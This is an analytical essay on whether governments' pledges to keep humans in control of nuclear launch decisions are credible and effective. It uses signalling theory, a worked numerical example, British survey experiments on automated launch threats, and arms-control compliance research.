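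Suppose, for example, that a state's nuclear forces have some level of automation between 0 and 10, and that its rival considers every level equally likely. The rival wants its alarm to match the true level, while the state wants the rival's alarm to be one point lower. If the state announced exact figures, it would have an incentive to understate them, and the rival would stop believing them. The state can still credibly send one of two vague messages. It calls its automation "limited" below 7 and "extensive" above 7, and the rival sets its alarm at the middle of the band, which is 3.5 or 8.5. A state at exactly 7 would like the rival's alarm to be 6, which is equally far from both, so states on either side of 7 have no reason to send the wrong message. But if the state wanted the rival's alarm to be 2.5 or more points below the true level, the rival could learn nothing from any message.

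By this reasoning, the vagueness of "human control" may be useful, because a rival might not believe a more exact pledge. But the vague message in the example is informative only because some states send the other message. No government is known to have answered the calls for a pledge by admitting to extensive automation. Either the states that pledged have little automation, or they all want so much to look safe that rivals cannot tell from their statements which ones rely on it heavily.

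Two sides that want exactly the same thing can tell each other the whole truth and believe what they hear. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that talk is useless when their interests are directly opposed. Nuclear rivals fall in between, because both want to avoid a war that starts by mistake, but each would also like to keep any advantage it has while the other relaxes.

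How much a pledge reveals about a state's plans depends largely on why the state would automate its launch system. The political scientist Brandon Yoder distinguishes reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, from coercive bargaining, in which they exaggerate their differences to gain leverage. A state that automated in secret to save time would have as much reason to promise human control as a state that meant to keep the promise. A state that automated to frighten its enemies would undermine its own threat by making that promise. A pledge is therefore better evidence that a state does not plan to threaten others with an automatic launch system than it is evidence that the state has no such system in secret.

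### Promises that cost something

A costly signal is a statement or act that is informative because its cost would deter an insincere sender. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they incur them in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they create a penalty for not following through later, such as voters' anger at a broken public commitment. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged that the reasoning against bluffing does not hold in every real case, and that the reason is a puzzle.

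According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), the economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea of tied hands in the 1950s to explain how the United States could credibly threaten war to defend its interests abroad. A public pledge of human control also ties a government's hands, at least in form. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes both unilateral policy statements on AI and votes in multilateral bodies as ways of tying hands. Britain, France and the United States made such statements but voted against Resolution 80/23, perhaps partly because they expected the resolution to constrain them more than their own statements did.

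Even a public promise may not constrain a leader much. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examined how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. They also point out that new people take office and the same people change their minds, so even an honest signal may be a poor guide to what a state does later.

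Patell and Guest were considering a harder case than pledges of human control, since a country with an overwhelming lead in AI would gain more by breaking its word. Voters might also care more about a broken nuclear pledge, because a mistaken launch would put their own lives at risk. But the point about changing intentions applies fully to the Lima statement, because Biden was about to leave office when he gave Xi his word.

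None of the pledges required a government to give up or spend anything in advance. A government could give up the option of launching on warning, at the risk of losing weapons in a surprise attack. It could also spend more on submarines and other forces that would survive such an attack, so that its leader would not have to launch quickly. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that such forces reduce the temptation to automate. Rivals can also watch shipyards more easily than software, so they may learn more from what a country builds than from what it promises. However, they may see the new submarines as a threat.

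### An example in numbers

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and claims that nobody can fake at the other. A hypothetical example shows how far a pledge must be from cheap talk before it changes what a state does.

Observers think a state is 90 per cent likely to be sincere, meaning it intends to keep humans in control. An insincere state plans to automate in secret. It gains 2 from being believed and loses 10 if others catch it. A sincere state has nothing to hide, so it always pledges.

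At a 10 per cent chance of detection, the insincere state's expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. That is less than the 2 it gains, so it pledges too. Since both kinds of state pledge, observers keep their estimate at 90 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is 3, so the insincere state does not pledge. Only sincere states do, so observers can raise their estimate to 100 per cent after a pledge. The insincere state's choice changes at a 20 per cent chance of detection, where its gain and expected loss are equal.

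More generally, if an insincere state pledges with probability q, the chance that a state which pledges is sincere is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1q)

If half of all insincere states pledge, the result is about 95 per cent.

If a state has already pledged and its leaders come to value secret automation at 5, they will give it up only if the expected loss from being caught exceeds 5. With a loss of 10 if caught, the chance of detection must be above 50 per cent.

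| Chance of detection | Expected loss | Does an insincere state pledge? | Observers' belief after a pledge | Does a state that has pledged give up automation worth 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | Yes | 90% | No |
| 30% | 3 | No | 100% | No |
| 60% | 6 | No | 100% | Yes |

At 30 per cent, observers can trust that the state meant its pledge at the time, but its leaders can still change their minds and break it.

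A larger penalty has the same effect as a higher chance of detection. If detection stayed at 10 per cent but the loss rose from 10 to 30, the insincere state would stay silent. To make a state give up automation worth 5, the loss would have to exceed 50. As a step in this direction, Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to announce in advance that they will impose penalties, such as economic sanctions, on any state that their intelligence agencies find building an automated launch system.

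The example leaves out false accusations. As long as nobody has defined human control, a rival could accuse an honest government of breaking its word. If an honest state also gains 2 from being believed, it would stay silent once the chance of losing 10 to a false accusation exceeded 20 per cent. Silence can also have other causes, such as Israel's refusal to say whether it has nuclear weapons, so observers cannot assume that every silent state is insincere.

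The real pledges probably belong in the top row, because other governments have little chance of detecting a secret change to software and no government has announced a penalty for breaking a pledge. Most of the states that made the pledges may well be sincere, but the pledges give their rivals little more reason to think so.

### Promising what one would do anyway

States keep most of their agreements, often without any threat of punishment, but governments can achieve this by signing only agreements that they will find easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), in response to scholars who had concluded that enforcement matters little. They compared that conclusion to the reasoning of a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district rehearse 75 per cent less than those in a neighbouring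 one but make no more mistakes, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Downs and colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this standard, several arms control agreements were shallow. SALT II, an American-Soviet agreement of the 1970s, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, much as the two sides already planned. The later INF Treaty and START agreement required real cuts. Downs and colleagues hesitate to call even these deep, because the Soviet political system was gone by the time they wrote, so the old Soviet plans were no longer a fair comparison.

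Deeper agreements need stronger penalties because each side has more to gain by cheating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A promise to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each country would answer cheating with two rounds of higher tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation would not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

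When Biden and Xi agreed on the Lima statement, it required little change, because no state was known to be planning an automated launch. The 2022 joint paper calls for more, because armed forces want to use AI for much of the work that informs a decision. But each of the three governments decides for itself which actions are "critical", so it can define the term to allow what it already planned to do.

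A promise can also become deeper while its wording stays the same. The Lima sentence would require a real sacrifice if better AI made automatic retaliation attractive to a government that feared for its forces. The sacrifice may also differ between countries. An interview in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses why Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, the pledges would need stronger penalties as automation became more tempting, but governments have not added any.

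Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticise, argued that states seldom break agreements on purpose. They blamed unclear texts, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes that nobody controls, and they preferred consultation to punishment. Their account fits a government that breaks its pledge without noticing because an ordinary intelligence system now uses AI. Better definitions would help prevent that kind of breach, but sanctions would not.

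States sometimes break clearly worded commitments too. The naval treaty that the great powers signed after the First World War left terms such as "naval base" undefined, but Japan and others also broke its clear limits on ships. According to research cited by Downs and colleagues, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics limited its response to those it knew about. Warships are much easier to see than software, so a breach of a pledge on human control would be even harder to detect and no easier to punish.

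### What a state might gain by automating

A pledge restrains a state only if the state would otherwise want to automate. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) provides some evidence on that from three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, humans keep control of the launch, while in the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if sensors detect a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

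In the first experiment, participants also read that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line from the later experiments, which made the two versions more alike. Members of the public read only one version, while members of parliament read both in random order.

| Participants | Date | Effect of automation on the believed chance of Russian nuclear use | Effect of automation on willingness to defy the threat |
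|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Higher | No significant effect |
| 117 members of parliament | October 2024 | None; about 39% in both versions | 9 percentage points lower |

Oddly, automation made the politicians more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought voters would forgive them for yielding to such an unprecedented threat.

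These experiments tested threats, and no participant read that Russia had promised human control. But they suggest that a state could gain some leverage by automating its launch system. If so, even the narrow Lima promise gives up something of value. The effects were modest, though, and a real government would have to convince its enemies that the system existed. Schwartz and Horowitz think this would be difficult, because no state would share its software and any state could bluff. Proving that a launch system is automated would thus be almost as hard as proving that humans control it.

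### The case that the pledges have an effect

The pledges' clearest effect is on what other governments say. The Arms Control Association now sees a "broad but loose consensus" for keeping a human in the loop on nuclear use. Before these pledges, most nuclear-armed states could have automated their launch systems without breaking any public promise, but seven of them would now be breaking one.

Critics at home could cite the pledge as much as rivals abroad could. An officer who thinks a proposed system goes too far can object that the government has promised otherwise. The objection is more likely to succeed if the promise also appears in law or orders, as part of it does in the United States. China has no publicly known equivalent, but Xi accepted the Lima sentence in person, and a Chinese officer might hesitate to propose something that contradicts him. Nobody has published an example from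 either country of an official stopping or changing a system by citing the pledge. Such a dispute would probably be secret, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against this effect.

A pledge could also lead to talks. Perry World House argues that concern about AI has already brought modest progress on nuclear risks outside traditional arms control, and that states may find more to agree on where the two subjects overlap than in either one alone. The Lima statement fits this argument, since Xi accepted it after China had broken off the nuclear talks. But the United States and China took another 22 months to agree on the AI safety channel. Neither Trump nor Xi is known to have credited the Lima statement for it, and worries about AI itself could explain it just as well.

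Schwartz and Horowitz also expect that breaking a pledge would damage a state's reputation. They favour an agreement among nuclear-armed states to prohibit automated launch, even though compliance would be hard or impossible to verify, because breaking a formal public commitment would do more damage. They want the agreement to be legally binding and written into each state's domestic law. They describe what Washington and Beijing have now as an informal agreement, which implies that breaking the present pledges would do less damage.

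Trump kept the promise of human control while he dismantled much of Biden's AI policy. Dropping the promise would certainly have alarmed people at home and abroad, and the administration gave up nothing by repeating it. His decision shows that no American president has yet wanted to disown the principle in public, but it doesn't show that the pledge changed American plans.

### The case that they have none

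No nuclear-armed state is known to have cancelled, delayed or redesigned a programme because of its pledge. This is only weak evidence that pledges about the launch decision have no effect, because there was probably no programme to automate that decision. The evidence is stronger for the 2022 joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which also covers the actions that inform a decision. Armed forces are buying software for that work, so a pledge that restrained them should have produced some visible change. None of the three states has published, for example, a rule on who must check a machine's warning.

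Governments have not agreed on definitions, and they continue to adopt AI. Kimball writes in Arms Control Today that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are "racing" to integrate AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command and control. Yuan (2026) describes Chinese interest in military AI, including for nuclear command and control, decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons systems.

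The pledges have not visibly slowed the adoption of AI, and the states that made them never said the pledges would. This adoption is not evidence that any state has broken its pledge, because the pledges allow AI to be used alongside humans.

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient". He wants the major nuclear-armed states to make it a formal commitment and to discuss technical "firebreaks" that would keep AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would give engineers something specific to build and test, which no pledge has yet done.

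### The risk of false reassurance

A pledge could do harm if it leads people to relax. Hill and Gerras (2024) write that American leaders tried to calm public fears during the Cold War by promising that a human in the loop would always control the use of nuclear weapons. The same phrase could calm fears today.

This objection partly conflicts with the argument that pledges are too easy to make for rivals to believe them, because a rival that ignores a pledge cannot be misled by it. Intelligence agencies have the means and the motive to look beyond official statements, so false reassurance is more likely among voters, legislators and governments without nuclear weapons. These groups might otherwise press for definitions or reviews.

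Officials could mislead themselves too, if they treat the presence of a human as proof of safety. Suppose a warning centre has one serious false alarm a year and its officers reject 95 per cent of such alarms. New software halves the number of false alarms, but the officers come to trust it and reject only 80 per cent. The number of false alarms that get past them doubles, from 0.05 to 0.1 a year, even though the software is better and the government has kept its pledge. Samotin (2026) notes that evidence on how armed forces actually work with AI remains limited, so governments are relying on human checks without knowing how well they work.

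Pledges might even make an automated threat more frightening. By Fearon's logic, a signal is more convincing when sending it does more harm to the sender. If nearly every nuclear-armed state has promised human control, a leader who openly broke that promise in a crisis would suffer more for it than one who had never made it, and enemies might take the threat more seriously. The risk is small because the same harm would deter most leaders from trying it, and it applies mainly to a leader who is already desperate.

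There is little direct evidence that the pledges do harm. No government is known to have dropped a safeguard because it had made a pledge, and campaigners for stricter rules have used the pledges to demand more. Mexico and its partners quoted them in Resolution 80/23, and Kimball builds his own proposals on them. The risk of false reassurance is still a reason to be exact about what governments have promised, but it is a weak argument against making the pledges.

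### What nobody has measured

No published survey experiment or wargame seems to test the effect of pledging human control. The interview in ChinaTalk mentions that AI systems are quicker to use force than humans in simulated wars. That is a reason to keep humans in control, but it does not show whether pledging to do so has any effect.

Researchers could adapt Schwartz and Horowitz's method by describing an ambiguous crisis to American or Chinese officials. One group would read that the other country had promised human control, a second would read that it had also published rules for checking machine warnings, and a third would read about neither. The officials would then estimate the chance of an automated launch and say whether they would raise their own forces' alert level. If the first and third groups gave the same answers, the promise alone had not affected their judgment. The experiment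 would not show whether the promise restrained the country that made it.

Comparing states with and without pledges will not settle whether the pledges change behavior either. There are only nine nuclear-armed states, and the two without a pledge, Israel and North Korea, differ from the rest in many other ways. Most of the seven pledges are also less than five years old, and no government is known to have faced a serious temptation to break one.

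The most useful evidence would come from inside governments. American and Chinese intelligence assessments from before and after the Lima statement of November 2024 would show whether it changed what each side believed about the other. Records of decisions to buy or reject software for nuclear command and control would show whether anyone cited a pledge and whether it affected the decision. Governments are likely to keep both secret for decades.
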